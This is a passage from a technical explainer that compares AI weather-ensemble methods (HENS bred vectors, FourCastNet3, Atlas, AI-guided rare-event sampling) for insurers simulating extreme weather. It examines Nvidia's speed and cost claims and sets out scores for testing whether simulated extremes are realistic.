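where $f_p$ and $f_u$ are the perturbed and unperturbed forecasts, and $h$ measures the size of their difference in each hemisphere. $\mathrm{RMSE}_{48}$ is the typical error of SFNO's two-day forecast for the channel in question, which gives each of the 74 channels a sensible scale. The factor of 0.35 came from tuning on the weather of 2018.

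Repeating the cycle filters the noise. If one pattern doubles with each cycle while another stays the same size, the first grows eightfold relative to the second over three cycles. Rescaling shrinks both by the same factor, so the growing pattern comes to dominate.

The noise goes only into the 500 hPa height because that field is smooth and steers weather systems outside the tropics. Adding separate noise to several channels could make them inconsistent, for example by adding water vapour to the whole column while drying the air near the ground. The network itself spreads the disturbance to the other channels more consistently. In one example from June 2020, the perturbation to air temperature averaged 0.56°C over land and 0.27°C over the ocean, although the original noise contained no information about coastlines.

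### From 58 members to 7,424

Each checkpoint breeds its own perturbations. With one bred vector per checkpoint, added and subtracted, the ensemble has 29 × 2 = 58 members. The full ensemble uses 128 bred vectors per checkpoint:

$$29 \times 128 \times 2 = 29 \times 256 = 7{,}424$$

Mahesh and colleagues tested the checkpoints and bred vectors separately. An ensemble of 29 checkpoints without bred vectors was too narrow at first because every member started from the same state. When they used bred vectors with only one checkpoint, the ensemble was too narrow at three to five days, when model errors matter more. Using both brought the spread-to-error ratio close to 1 at longer lead times, but the ensemble was still too narrow in the first days for most variables.

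To score the 58-member version, they used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

Here $y$ is what happened, and $X$ and $X'$ are two members drawn at random. A lower score is better. The first term raises the score when members are far from the outcome, and the second lowers it when members are far from each other. In the example of the wind that will be either 10 or 30, a single forecast of 20 scores 10, but an ensemble with half its members at each speed scores 5.

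Over 732 forecasts from 2020, HENS was about 12 to 18 hours behind ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on four of five variables, so its five-day forecast was about as good as ECMWF's forecast for five and a half days or slightly more. The two performed equally well on east-west wind near the surface. Mahesh and colleagues accepted the gap because they wanted to sample the tail of the distribution rather than beat ECMWF on average accuracy.

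Going from 58 members to 7,424 adds starting states but no new checkpoints. The formula for members that share a starting year also applies to members that share a checkpoint. If two members from the same checkpoint had a correlation of 0.01 in whether they crossed a threshold, the 7,424 members would be equivalent to about 2,090 independent ones, and adding more bred vectors could not raise that above 2,900. A user can estimate the real correlation by comparing how often each checkpoint's members cross the threshold.

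### FourCastNet3: one network with random inputs

A network can also learn the right amount of spread during training. In *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), the network receives eight maps of random noise as extra inputs at each six-hour step, with patterns ranging from planet-wide to regional. Each map keeps about 37% of its previous value and adds fresh noise, so the noise is partly correlated over time. Each sequence of noise maps produces one member, and each step needs only a single pass through the network.

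For each training example, the network produced 16 members, and Bonev and colleagues adjusted its weights to improve the members' CRPS. If the CRPS were computed only at individual grid points, shuffling the members independently at every point would leave the scores unchanged but make the maps physically meaningless. Such maps would be useless for insurance, because a storm's total loss depends on which places it hits together. Bonev and colleagues therefore added a second CRPS term, computed on the spherical harmonics, which rewards realistic patterns at every scale.

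The network first learned to make six-hour predictions from hourly data for 1980 to 2016. It was then trained on four-step rollouts, and finally trained further on data from 2012 to 2016 to bring it closer to the recent climate.

In tests on 2020 data, FourCastNet3 beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and nearly matched GenCast. The spread of its 50-member ensemble was slightly too wide during the first day, then somewhat too narrow, and gradually approached the right level. The model was trained with 16 members, and Bonev and colleagues see its good result with 50 as a reason to try larger ensembles, although this test did not cover the far tail.

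### Atlas: random at coarse scale, deterministic in the detail

Atlas, the network behind Earth-2 Medium Range, splits each prediction into two parts. Kossaifi and colleagues first reduce the weather maps to a 1° grid, which has about one-sixteenth as many points as the original. A network with at least 2.4 billion weights uses the present and previous coarse maps to predict how they will change over the next six hours. A decoder with 1.8 billion weights then restores the fine detail, using the present state at full resolution.

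The stated justification for the coarse grid is partly physical, because nobody can exactly predict features smaller than about 70 km six hours ahead. Only the coarse stage is random. The decoder always produces the same local detail from the same present state and coarse change. The ensemble may therefore understate how much wind or rain could vary within one coarse grid cell, which matters for estimating damage to individual buildings.

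Kossaifi and colleagues trained three versions of the coarse stage. The most accurate uses a stochastic interpolant, a random path that leads from the present state to the coming change. The network learns the drift $b$ in

$$dX_t = b(X_t, z_0, t)\,dt + \sigma(t)\,dW_t, \qquad X_0 = z_0$$

where $z_0$ is the present coarse state and $dW_t$ is a small random push. The time $t$ runs from 0 to 1 within a single six-hour prediction, and $X_1$ is the predicted change. Solving the equation again with different pushes gives a different member.

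The diffusion version starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the present state. The CRPS version resembles FourCastNet3. It receives 3,328 random numbers and produces its prediction in one pass, which makes it nearly 30 times faster than the interpolant.

The tests used 56 members and 28 starting dates in 2020. The interpolant version beat GenCast over the first week, after which the two were about level. The diffusion version roughly matched GenCast except on the 500 hPa height, where it was worse. The CRPS version was worse than GenCast for the first two days and better at around days eight to ten.

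The fast CRPS version also had the narrowest ensemble, which makes it a risky choice for sampling extremes. Kossaifi and colleagues suspect that, during training, the part of the score that penalizes error outweighs the part that rewards spread. The interpolant's ensemble was only slightly too narrow.

Atlas has one advantage for flood work because its 75 variables include total rainfall. FourCastNet3 predicts 72 variables but, like SFNO, does not predict rainfall.

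### The model matters more than the perturbation

HENS is based partly on the belief that bred vectors work better than simple noise. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They built 50-member ensembles in four ways with each of three deterministic networks: SFNO, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and the Chinese model FuXi. Two of the methods used different kinds of smooth random noise, and the other two used different kinds of bred vector, one of them from HENS. The team ran forecasts of up to ten days for August 2022, when Pakistan had catastrophic floods and China had a record heatwave.

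The choice of network explained most of the variation in CRPS and in the error of the ensemble mean, while the choice of perturbation explained less than 10%. The perturbation mattered more for the spread on the first day, when it explained 30–50% of the variation in most variables, but its influence faded over the forecast. Smooth noise did slightly better overall than bred vectors.

Almeida and colleagues explain why this seems to contradict the earlier finding that Gaussian noise gives too little spread. The earlier work used weaker noise with no spatial pattern, while they used smooth noise and tuned the size of each perturbation before comparing the methods. Their result suggests that the size of a perturbation matters more than its exact pattern, as long as the pattern is smooth.

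They also compared the perturbed networks with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and with AIFS ENS, an ECMWF network trained to produce ensembles. These two had the highest probabilistic skill overall, though the gap was sometimes small. One score measures how well a forecast separates extreme days from other days, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no skill. For extreme heat in China one day ahead, GraphCast with Gaussian noise scored about 0.94 and AIFS ENS 0.96. GraphCast also beat the physics-based ensemble on this measure in forecasts up to six days ahead.

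SFNO did badly on extreme rain in Pakistan, scoring below 0.44 at every lead time, while GraphCast reached 0.86 on the first day. SFNO's rainfall comes from a separate network trained on ERA5 rather than on SFNO's own forecasts, and Almeida and colleagues think this may explain the weakness. For anyone using SFNO for floods, this step is worth checking before deciding how to perturb the starting state.

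The study used the HENS perturbations without the multiple checkpoints, so it did not test HENS as a whole. It also covers only one month, on a 1° grid. Still, it weakens the case for bred vectors. If differences between models matter so much, the case for using several checkpoints may even be stronger, although checkpoints of one architecture differ far less than SFNO and GraphCast do.

### From 15 days to a season

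JBA's 112-day simulations took 448 six-hour steps, compared with 60 for a 15-day forecast. Simulations this long also serve a different purpose, and a network that is excellent at short forecasts can be poor at them. Over the first week or two, a good member should resemble the weather that followed. By the third month, no model can predict the weather on a given day, so the members should instead reproduce the climate, with the right number of storms, of the right strength, in the right places.

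Small errors have more time to accumulate in a longer run. If a network wrongly warmed the air by 0.005°C at each step and nothing corrected the error, the air would be 0.3°C too warm after 15 days, which would be easy to miss, and more than 2°C too warm after 112 days. Real networks may correct part of such an error, or they may make it worse as each step takes them further from the states they were trained on.

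Some networks also lose fine detail, so storms become weaker and smoother. Others build up spurious small-scale noise, which in physics-based models can be an early sign that the simulation is about to break down. Researchers check for both problems by comparing the strength of the waves at each scale with that in ERA5. In FourCastNet3, wave strength was still within about 20% of ERA5's at each scale after 15 days, and Bonev and colleagues report that its forecasts remained stable for 60 days.

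Bonev and colleagues attribute some of this stability to predicting the next state directly. A network that predicts only the change must add it to the current map, so any flaw in that map carries over to the next one and can grow. Atlas predicts the change, and Kossaifi and colleagues found that this improved its forecasts. The two findings are compatible because the tests of Atlas stopped at 15 days, and the flaws Bonev and colleagues are concerned about appear in long rollouts.

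A network can remain stable for 60 days and still simulate a season badly. Its storms may be sharp but too few, or its jet stream may be in the wrong place. An insurer would need to compare the average weather, its variability and the number of storms in each month of the rollout with records from many past years. SFNO and FourCastNet3 also do not take sea temperature as an input, so as the influence of the starting atmosphere fades, little remains to distinguish an El Niño winter from any other.

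### Using AI to choose which simulations to continue

Most of the computing in a large ensemble goes to simulating ordinary weather. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that concentrates the computing on rare events while keeping track of their probabilities. A physics-based model produces all the weather, and an AI model only estimates which simulations are likely to lead to a rare event.

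Lancelin and colleagues used PlaSim, a simplified climate model, and trained the AI model on 100 years of its output. The target was the average temperature over France, or over the US Midwest, in the week beginning 1 August. They started 400 PlaSim simulations on 2 July and selected among them every five days, skipping the first few selections to let the simulations drift apart. At each selection, the AI model made 100 forecasts of the target week from each simulation, and the average forecast temperature became that simulation's score. The researchers then copied simulations with high scores and ended some with low scores. They added a tiny disturbance to each copy so that it would develop differently.

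At the first selection, a simulation with score $\theta_i$ gets weight $w_i = e^{C\theta_i}$, where $C$ sets how strict the selection is. Its expected number of copies is $w_i$ divided by the average weight. Later selections use the change in score since the previous selection.

Copying hot simulations would exaggerate the chance of a heatwave, so the method adjusts how much each simulation counts. Suppose four simulations have weights of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The method splits the first into two copies, each counting half as much as before, and leaves the second unchanged. It keeps one of the last two, chosen at random, and counts it double. There are still four simulations with a total probability of 1, but more of them are heading for extreme heat.

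If the AI forecast is poor, the method wastes computing time on copies of the wrong simulations, but the result stays unbiased because the correction accounts for every copy. This is an advantage over using the AI model to generate the weather.

Lancelin and colleagues checked the method against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim simulations. With 400 simulations, it gave accurate return periods up to the 50,000-year limit of the comparison, while 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only to about 50 years. An older method, which selected simulations by their current temperature, failed beyond about 100 years. Extreme value theory, fitted to 400 simulations, gave a range that included the right answer but was up to four times as wide as the new method's for events expected about once in 10,000 years.

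For a 10,000-year heatwave, the method was generally more than 100 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The exception was the precision of the estimated probability for France, where the gain peaked at about 25 times and fell to 10 times for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues think sampling error probably explains this decline.

They also ran the AI model by itself 50,000 times. After about a simulated month, both its average temperature and its variability were wrong, and its return periods were unreliable even for events expected once a decade. Event sets built purely from AI simulations could have similar errors, although this result comes from one network trained on a simplified model, and other networks could do better.

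The method has been demonstrated only for heatwaves in PlaSim, and it cannot correct PlaSim's errors in simulating the real climate. Each experiment targets one quantity, in one region, at one time of year. An insurer with buildings along the whole US coast would need many experiments or a score that approximates the loss on its portfolio. Hurricanes might be harder because the AI model would have to forecast their tracks and strength well enough to rank the simulations.

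### Generating the days before a chosen disaster

In *Extremes on Rewind*, Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026) started from a disaster and generated the weather that might have led to it. They used cBottle-video, an Nvidia diffusion model that produces 12 global weather maps at once, spaced six hours apart and covering 66 hours. During training, the model had to fill in missing maps from the ones it received, so a user can supply only the last map and let the model generate the previous eleven.

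Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences for each of three disasters: the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, Superstorm Sandy in 2012 and Hurricane Ian in 2022. The spread in 500 hPa height among the generated starting states was 84–89% of the spread in ordinary forecasts of the same length.

Hurricane Ian crossed Florida before striking South Carolina. Of the 1,000 generated sequences that ended with the South Carolina landfall, 848 had a storm that hit Florida first, in many different places, 99 had one that missed Florida entirely, and 53 had no detectable storm at the beginning. An insurer could estimate how much each of these alternative tracks would have cost.

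The 848 sequences describe possible histories given the ending, according to a model whose accuracy at this task nobody has established. They do not show that Florida had an 85% chance of being hit, or how often such an ending occurs. They could supply scenarios for a stress test, but not the frequencies that a catastrophe model needs.

Some of the histories are also doubtful. In the real heatwave, temperatures climbed quickly, but all 1,000 generated sequences began 0.4°C to 5.8°C too warm and then stayed roughly steady. In all three cases, the real starting pattern of the 500 hPa height lay outside the range of the generated ones. Further from the supplied map, the generated winds also became inconsistent with the pressure pattern.

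Lin and colleagues then gave the model impossible tasks. They had it connect a Texas heatwave in August to a Texas freeze in February as if they were 66 hours apart, and it produced a sequence with no sign that anything was wrong. When they swapped the start and end of Sandy, it dissolved one storm and created another. They suggest that users should eventually check each history by running a physics-based model forward from the history's starting state to see whether it reaches the disaster. That check would add back much of the computing that the method saves. The model's 100 km grid is also too coarse for estimating damage without downscaling.

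### Which method suits which question

| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bred vectors | They target the errors that grow fastest | Almeida and colleagues found smooth noise at least as good |
| Smooth random noise | It is simple and needs no extra runs of the network | Its size needs tuning for each network |
| Several checkpoints | They reveal results that depend on one training run | Training 29 took about 119,000 GPU-hours, and they share some errors |
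| FourCastNet3 | One network gives good spread and stays stable for 60 days | It has no rainfall, and all members share one set of weights |
| Atlas with the interpolant | It predicts rainfall and has the best scores in the first week | Tests stop at 15 days, and each member takes longer to generate |
| Rare-event sampling | It gives probabilities for very rare events from few simulations | It needs a physics-based model and a separate experiment for each target |
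| A fixed final state | It gives many possible histories of one disaster | It gives no frequencies, and some histories may be impossible |

For a storm that is already forming, FourCastNet3 or Atlas looks like a better starting point than HENS, because both forecast more accurately and neither needs separate perturbations to create spread. For whole seasons the choice is less clear, because JBA has already run SFNO for 112 days, while FourCastNet3 has better published scores but a shorter record.

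Users can also combine these methods. They could train several copies of FourCastNet3 and draw members from each to see whether an extreme depends on one set of weights. They could also add noise to the starting state to account for errors in it, which Bonev and colleagues list as future work. Each addition changes the spread, so users would have to recheck the calibration before counting extremes.

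## Checking the claims about speed and size

In the quotations Nellis published, Pritchard did not say what trained AI is 1,000 times faster than, or how he measured the difference. Nvidia is more specific in its AXA article, where it reports that SFNO simulates a year of weather in 12.8 minutes on one GPU, while ECMWF's physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) needs one hour on 1,000 computers (nodes) with two processors each.

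In elapsed time, SFNO is only 4.7 times faster than the IFS. The large factor comes from comparing device time, which is the number of machines multiplied by the hours each one runs. The IFS uses 1,000 node-hours and SFNO about 0.21 GPU-hours, a ratio of about 4,700. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues first published the comparison in *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators* (2023), putting the speedup at close to 5,000, "with the caveat of differing hardware".

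Device time is the better measure for an insurer building an event set, because the insurer pays for machines by the hour and can run independent members side by side. Elapsed time matters more when a hurricane is two days from landfall.

### What the comparison leaves out

The IFS figure goes back to a 2020 memorandum, *The ECMWF Scalability Programme*, which lists an ensemble run of 51 members, each 15 days long, that took 82 minutes on 1,530 nodes. That is 998 node-hours per simulated year, so this run is probably the source of the "one hour on 1,000 nodes". If so, the hour applies to short forecasts run in parallel. Each member had 30 nodes, and at that pace one continuous year would take about 33 hours, roughly 150 times as long as SFNO takes.

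The IFS ensemble also simulated more than SFNO does. It used an 18 km grid with 91 vertical levels and included the ocean, waves and land surface, while SFNO predicts 74 variables on a grid of about 28 km. Halving the grid spacing of a physics model requires roughly eight times as much computing, because there are four times as many columns of air and the time steps must be about half as long. ECMWF's figures are consistent with this. Its 9 km forecast needed nearly 13 times as much computing per simulated day as the 18 km ensemble, or about 8.5 times after allowing for its extra vertical levels.

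The 12.8-minute figure is for a 2023 SFNO that was smaller than the one in HENS. Mahesh and colleagues' HENS run works out at about 38 minutes of A100 GPU time per simulated year, including time spent saving results. JBA's works out at about 22 minutes on an L40S, another type of GPU. The same 1,000 node-hours is therefore about 1,600 times the device time for HENS and 2,700 times that for JBA.

The saving also depends on hourly prices. If an hour on a GPU costs three times as much as an hour on a node, a 4,700-fold reduction in device time is about a 1,600-fold reduction in cost.

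### The same test for newer models

*Data-driven ensemble forecasting with the AIFS*, by Alexe, Lang and colleagues, gives a more recent baseline. One 15-day member of the 9 km IFS ensemble takes about an hour on 96 processors, not counting the time to write output. Their diffusion model, an early version of ECMWF's AI ensemble, takes 2.5 minutes on one A100.

Other AI models differ widely in speed. Bonev and colleagues report that FourCastNet3 produces a 60-day forecast in under four minutes on one GPU, so a 15-day forecast should take about a minute. GenCast needs about 25 minutes per member on an H100 GPU, according to *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution with two-sided transport attention* (2026). In *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026), Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues estimate 38 minutes for Atlas on a GH200, one of Nvidia's faster chips. They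 ran the interpolant version, the most accurate of Atlas's three versions.

| Model | Time per 15-day member on one GPU | Faster than the IFS by the clock | Less device time (GPU against processor) | GPU-hours for 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet3 | about 1 min | 60 times | 5,800 times | 170 |
| SFNO, as run in HENS | 1.6 min | 39 times | 3,700 times | 260 |
| ECMWF's diffusion model (1° grid) | 2.5 min | 24 times | 2,300 times | 420 |
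| GenCast | 25 min | 2.4 times | 230 times | 4,200 |
| Atlas, most accurate version | 38 min | 1.6 times | 150 times | 6,300 |

In device time, "1,000 times faster" understates the speedup for FourCastNet3 and SFNO but greatly overstates it for Atlas. But Pritchard was speaking at the launch of Medium Range, which is based on Atlas, and Business Today's *Nvidia launches Earth-2 AI models for weather forecasting* (2026) applied his figure to the new system. The fast version of Atlas would need only about 80 seconds per member, but it also had the narrowest ensemble.

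These factors still compare a 9 km physics model with networks on coarser grids. By the rule of eight, running the IFS at 28 km would take about one-thirtieth of the computing, which would cut the networks' advantage to a factor of roughly 190 for FourCastNet3, 120 for SFNO and 5 for Atlas. Nvidia could fairly answer that a coarser IFS would also forecast less well, while FourCastNet3 and Atlas beat the full ensemble on many standard scores. That is a good answer for ordinary forecasts but a weaker one for an insurer who needs the peak wind at a particular address, because part of the physics model's extra computing goes into its finer grid.

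AI models have also become slower as they have improved. *Pangu-Weather* (2022) reports that the original FourCastNet took 0.28 seconds per forecast day on an A100. HENS takes about 6 seconds and Atlas about 150, on a newer chip.

### Energy and training

ECMWF (2025) also gives a figure of 1,000, but for energy. When it made its AI ensemble operational in July 2025, it said the ensemble produced forecasts more than 10 times faster than the physics-based system and used about 1,000 times less energy. The AI ensemble runs at a coarser resolution, 31 km compared with 9 km for the physics-based system.

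*Scaling IFS to 1 km and beyond* (Hadade, 2025) allows an independent estimate of the difference in energy use. In its benchmarks on two European supercomputers, the 9 km IFS simulated between 333 and 738 days per megawatt-hour. At that rate, 10,000 members of 15 days each would use between 200 and 450 megawatt-hours. The same number of HENS members needs about 260 GPU-hours on A100s, or about 0.1 megawatt-hours if each GPU draws its rated 400 watts. IFS would therefore use between 2,000 and 4,300 times as much energy. This estimate leaves out cooling and the computers that house the GPUs, and it doesn't adjust for the difference between the models' grids.

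Most such comparisons rely on estimates of this kind. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) reports that no operational weather system, physical or AI, publishes measured energy use for its forecasts, and it estimates the figures from running times and the rated power of the chips. In the same paper, GraphCast's efficiency score falls from 803 to 0.45 when the calculation includes the energy used for training.

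By saying "once trained", Pritchard excludes the computing used for training. Training the HENS checkpoints took 119,000 GPU-hours, enough to generate about 460 ensembles of 10,000 members each. An insurer that downloads the finished checkpoints doesn't pay for that training, but one that wants to retrain the network to produce stronger hurricanes would have to pay for at least some of it.

### What a 10,000-member ensemble costs

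For each start date, HENS took 45 minutes on 256 A100s and used 21 terabytes of disk. All 92 start dates took 18,432 GPU-hours and about 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes). At the same rate, increasing the ensemble from 7,424 members to 10,000 would need about 260 GPU-hours per start date (about an hour on 256 GPUs, or 11 days on one) and 28 terabytes of disk.

JBA's 1,008 winters, about 300 simulated years, used 110 GPU-hours on L40S machines rented in the cloud, according to Nvidia. At that rate, 10,000 years would take about 3,700 GPU-hours. Gao spent about $130 to simulate 50 years on an older GPU, so 10,000 years would cost about $26,000. Gao compares this with conventional catastrophe models that take more than two years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, but the comparison is uneven because the $130 covered only the raw weather simulation. Gao left downscaling, calibration and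 checking against commercial models for later work.

Downscaling can take more computing time than generating the weather. In *HiRO-ACE* (2025), a 1° network related to ACE2 simulates 1,500 years a day on one H100, or about one minute per year. A second network then adds 3 km detail, which takes about 45 minutes per year for a 16° by 16° patch, roughly large enough for Florida and the neighbouring Gulf states. For 10,000 years, generating the global weather would take 160 GPU-hours, and adding detail for that one patch would take 7,500. The developers expect they could make the second step about ten times faster. An insurer could save more time by downscaling only the days with a damaging storm.

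### Why storage becomes the constraint

Each HENS member takes up about 3 gigabytes because it contains 61 snapshots of 12 variables at more than a million grid points. Cheaper computing does not reduce this size. If a GPU costs $2 an hour and storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, generating 10,000 members costs about $520, and storing them costs about $560 every month.

Moving the data is a further problem. Mahesh and colleagues had 100 terabytes of fast temporary disk, which could hold the output for fewer than five of their 92 start dates. They copied each date's output to slower long-term storage while the GPUs generated the next, then deleted the original from the fast disk. Each run took 45 minutes, but copying its output with ordinary Linux commands took about four hours, so a backlog would have built up. Software that sends many streams in parallel cut the copying time to 15 minutes.

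They also saved only 12 variables, estimating that saving every channel would have taken about 25 petabytes. However, their figure of 173 terabytes per variable implies about 13 petabytes for SFNO's 74 channels. Some of the 12 variables, such as the heat index, were not SFNO outputs. The team calculated them on the GPU during the run, so it did not have to save every variable used in the calculations.

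An insurer can save much more storage by keeping only the region it needs. Six variables from JBA's 1,008 winters would take up about 11 terabytes for the whole globe, but about 20 gigabytes for a 10° box around the Elbe.

### Saving the recipe instead of the weather

SFNO is deterministic, so a user can recreate an ensemble member from its inputs without storing the output. In HENS, a random seed fixes the noise that starts the breeding cycle. A user who has the ERA5 starting data and the same software therefore needs only the member's seed, checkpoint and start date to recreate it.

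This allows an insurer to work in two passes:

1. Run all 10,000 members, but save only a few numbers for each, such as the storm's track, its peak wind near insured property and the inputs needed to recreate it.
2. Rank the members by those numbers, rerun the worst 100 and save every variable.

At the speed of HENS, the second pass would take under three GPU-hours and produce about 2 terabytes. The summary has to include whatever makes a storm expensive, because if it records only peak wind, the insurer may miss a slow, wet storm that causes a catastrophic flood.

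Mahesh and colleagues checked that they could regenerate particular members on their own system, but they warn that a software update may change the random numbers a seed produces and that GPUs do not always repeat a calculation exactly. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS* model page similarly warns that users cannot exactly reproduce its official forecasts.

Small differences matter more in long simulations. If an error doubles each day, a difference in the seventh significant digit takes about 23 days to become as large as the weather itself. A 15-day hurricane simulation should therefore be almost the same on different hardware, but the last months of a 112-day winter simulation could show different weather. If a price or a capital figure depends on a particular event, the insurer should save the data for that event. Mahesh and colleagues suggest keeping checksums, short codes calculated from the original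 output, to check whether a regenerated member is identical.

### Nvidia's other speed figures

FourCastNet3's "8 to 60 times faster" compares elapsed time. The model takes one minute per member, while GenCast's developers reported eight minutes on a Google chip and the IFS takes an hour on 96 processors. The factor of 60 is much smaller than Pritchard's 1,000, but it corresponds to a factor of about 5,800 in device time once the 96 processors are counted.

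Nvidia's *Earth-2* product page advertises that CorrDiff makes downscaling 500 times faster and 10,000 times more energy-efficient. The baseline is a system running on ordinary processors, according to heise online's *Nvidia releases three open-source AI models for weather forecasting*. The speedup applies to the step that adds local detail, so it would be wrong to multiply it by the speedup of a global model. In Nvidia's January announcement, the Israel Meteorological Service, which uses CorrDiff in operation, reported a 90% reduction in compute time at 2.5 km, or a factor of 10. Both figures may be right, since a weather service also has to run everything around the neural network, but the factor of 10 is probably a better guide to how much compute time a new user will save.

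The largest claim is also one of the oldest. The developers of the original FourCastNet claimed a speedup of 45,000 times over conventional forecasting.

### Looking for the 10,000-member ensemble

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public documentation of an insurer running a 10,000-member ensemble. The largest comparable runs are smaller:

| Run | Members | Length of each |
|---|---|---|
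| HENS, for each of 92 start dates | 7,424 | 15 days |
| Nvidia's Hurricane Helene demonstration | 1,024 | not stated |
| JBA's winter floods | 1,008 | up to 112 days |
| A FourCastNet demonstration by Nvidia | 1,000 | 21 days |
| Lin and colleagues' reconstructed disasters, for each event | 1,000 | 66 hours |

Only JBA's run comes from an insurance trial. HENS is a research dataset, and scientists were still using the same 7,424 members in July 2026, for example in *Anomalous Diffusion of Tropical Cyclones Observed in Huge Ensembles of Hindcasts* (2026). Nvidia doesn't say how many members AXA's own runs had.

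Pritchard may have been adding up members from several start dates, as JBA's total does. Nvidia's published settings for the trial use 8 checkpoints with 18 members each, or 144 members per start date, so JBA's total of 1,008 corresponds to seven start dates. Counted the same way, HENS has 683,008 members, and an insurer could reach 10,000 with ten start dates of 1,000 members each. He may also have been rounding up from HENS, or thinking of the 10,000-year simulations that are common in catastrophe modelling.

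He may just as well have meant the claim literally. Nvidia works directly with insurers, who have little reason to publish their internal runs, and 260 GPU-hours would cost a large insurer very little. The claim is plausible, but nobody outside those companies can check it, or find out which model they ran and whether the 10,000 members shared a start date.

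## Testing whether the simulated extremes are realistic

A 10,000-member ensemble helps an insurer only if its worst storms are about as strong and as frequent as real ones would be. Forecasters' standard tests for moderately rare weather are a good place to start, because an ensemble that fails them is unlikely to be right about anything rarer. The historical record contains too few great disasters to test the rarest events in the same way. The evidence on those events comes mostly from experiments on the neural networks themselves, and researchers disagree about what it means.

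### Spread and reliability

The spread-error ratio comes first, because an ensemble with a ratio well below 1 is too narrow and will understate extremes. If the weather and the $n$ members are all draws from one distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the ensemble mean $\bar{x}$ is

$$E\left[(\bar{x}-y)^2\right] = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $y$ is the weather that followed. With 50 members the second term adds only 2%, so the spread and the error should be almost equal.

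The 58-member version of HENS had a narrow spread in the first days, but Mahesh and colleagues found that its ratio was comparable overall to that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

The spread-to-error ratio is an average, so an ensemble that is too wide in the tropics and too narrow over Europe can still score 1. It also doesn't show whether the ensemble's misses were too high or too low. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that the spread of ECMWF's land temperature forecasts in 2022 was only 65–70% of the error in short forecasts. They then ranked each observation against the ensemble members. Far more observations fell above all the members than below them all, so when the ensemble missed, it was usually too cold. An insurer should run the same check for its own region and hazard.

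A reliability diagram compares forecast probabilities with how often the event occurred. For example, the user collects every forecast that gave a 30% chance of extreme heat and calculates how often, as a percentage, extreme heat followed. If the forecast and observed percentages match at every level, the points lie on the diagonal and the ensemble passes the test.

For summer 2023, Mahesh and colleagues defined extreme heat as a temperature above the 95th percentile for the place, month and time of day. HENS and the ECMWF ensemble were similarly reliable at forecasting it five and ten days ahead. But HENS's ten-day probabilities for strong winds and extreme cold were unreliable when they exceeded 50%. For a property insurer, the wind problem probably matters more than the good result for heat.

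The 95th percentile is also not very extreme, since temperatures above it occur about one time in twenty. The diagram can't reliably test much rarer events, because even 10,000 independent forecasts that each give an event a 0.1% chance should be followed by only about ten events, too few to tell 0.1% from 0.15%. A forecaster who gave every day a 5% chance of extreme heat would also pass, without ever identifying a hot day.

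### Scores for extreme weather

Scoring forecasts only on the days when something extreme happened rewards exaggeration. A model that predicted a hurricane every day would look excellent, because its false alarms would fall on days that aren't scored. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids it by scoring every day but ignoring differences below a threshold $t$. It replaces each value $x$ with $v(x)=\max(x,t)$ and then applies the ordinary CRPS:

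$$\mathrm{twCRPS} = E|v(X)-v(y)| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|v(X)-v(X')|$$

Suppose the threshold is 40°C and an ensemble has two members, at 38°C and 41°C. The score treats them as 40°C and 41°C. If the temperature reaches 43°C, the score is 2.25. If it reaches 36°C, the score is 0.25, a small penalty for the false alarm. A model passes if it scores lower than a good reference forecast. HENS scored slightly better than the ECMWF ensemble on heat above the 95th percentile in summer 2023.

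An ensemble can score well on extremes mostly because of its forecasts for days without them. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested WeatherNext 2, an AI ensemble from Google DeepMind, on record heat two days ahead. It scored 21% better than ECMWF's ensemble, but about 99% of the improvement came from cases in which no record was broken. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but an insurer also needs to know how well the ensemble represents the disasters that do happen. The insurer should therefore split the score into the part from cases with an extreme and the part from cases without one.

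The Extreme Forecast Index (EFI) measures how unusual a forecast is by the model's own standards. The user first runs the model for many past dates to establish its climate, and then calculates

$$\mathrm{EFI} = \frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^1 \frac{Q-Q_f(Q)}{\sqrt{Q(1-Q)}}\,dQ$$

Here $Q_f(Q)$ is the share of members below the $Q$th quantile of that climate. The index is 1 if every member is hotter than anything in the model's climate. It is 0 if the forecast looks like an ordinary day. For each place and start date, ECMWF builds its climate from 1,980 simulated values, using 11 members for each of 9 nearby dates in each of 20 years. HENS used 12 members instead of 11 because its perturbations come in pairs.

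The index measures how unusual a forecast is, so the user checks its accuracy separately, by testing how well high values separate days that turned out extreme from days that did not. HENS and the ECMWF ensemble did about equally well on this test up to seven days ahead, the longest lead time compared. At lead times approaching two weeks, much of HENS's skill came from the strong El Niño of 2023.

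The EFI can confirm the timing of extremes while missing a large error in their strength, which is a serious limitation for an insurer. If a network makes all its storms 20% too weak, its simulated climate is also 20% too weak, so the index still flags the right days.

In all these comparisons, Mahesh and colleagues scored HENS against ERA5 and the ECMWF ensemble against ECMWF's own operational analysis, its best estimate of the current weather. That is common practice, but small differences between the ensembles' scores don't mean much, because the references differ most at the extremes.

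### Realistic maps and realistic climates

Scores at individual grid points can't show whether a member looks like real weather, but comparing the strength of its waves with those in ERA5 can help. Each member should keep its fine detail, while the ensemble mean should lose it because the members put the same storm in different places. The HENS mean blurred in much the same way as ECMWF's. The HENS members kept the fine detail they started with, but they started with somewhat less than ERA5 and never recovered the rest.

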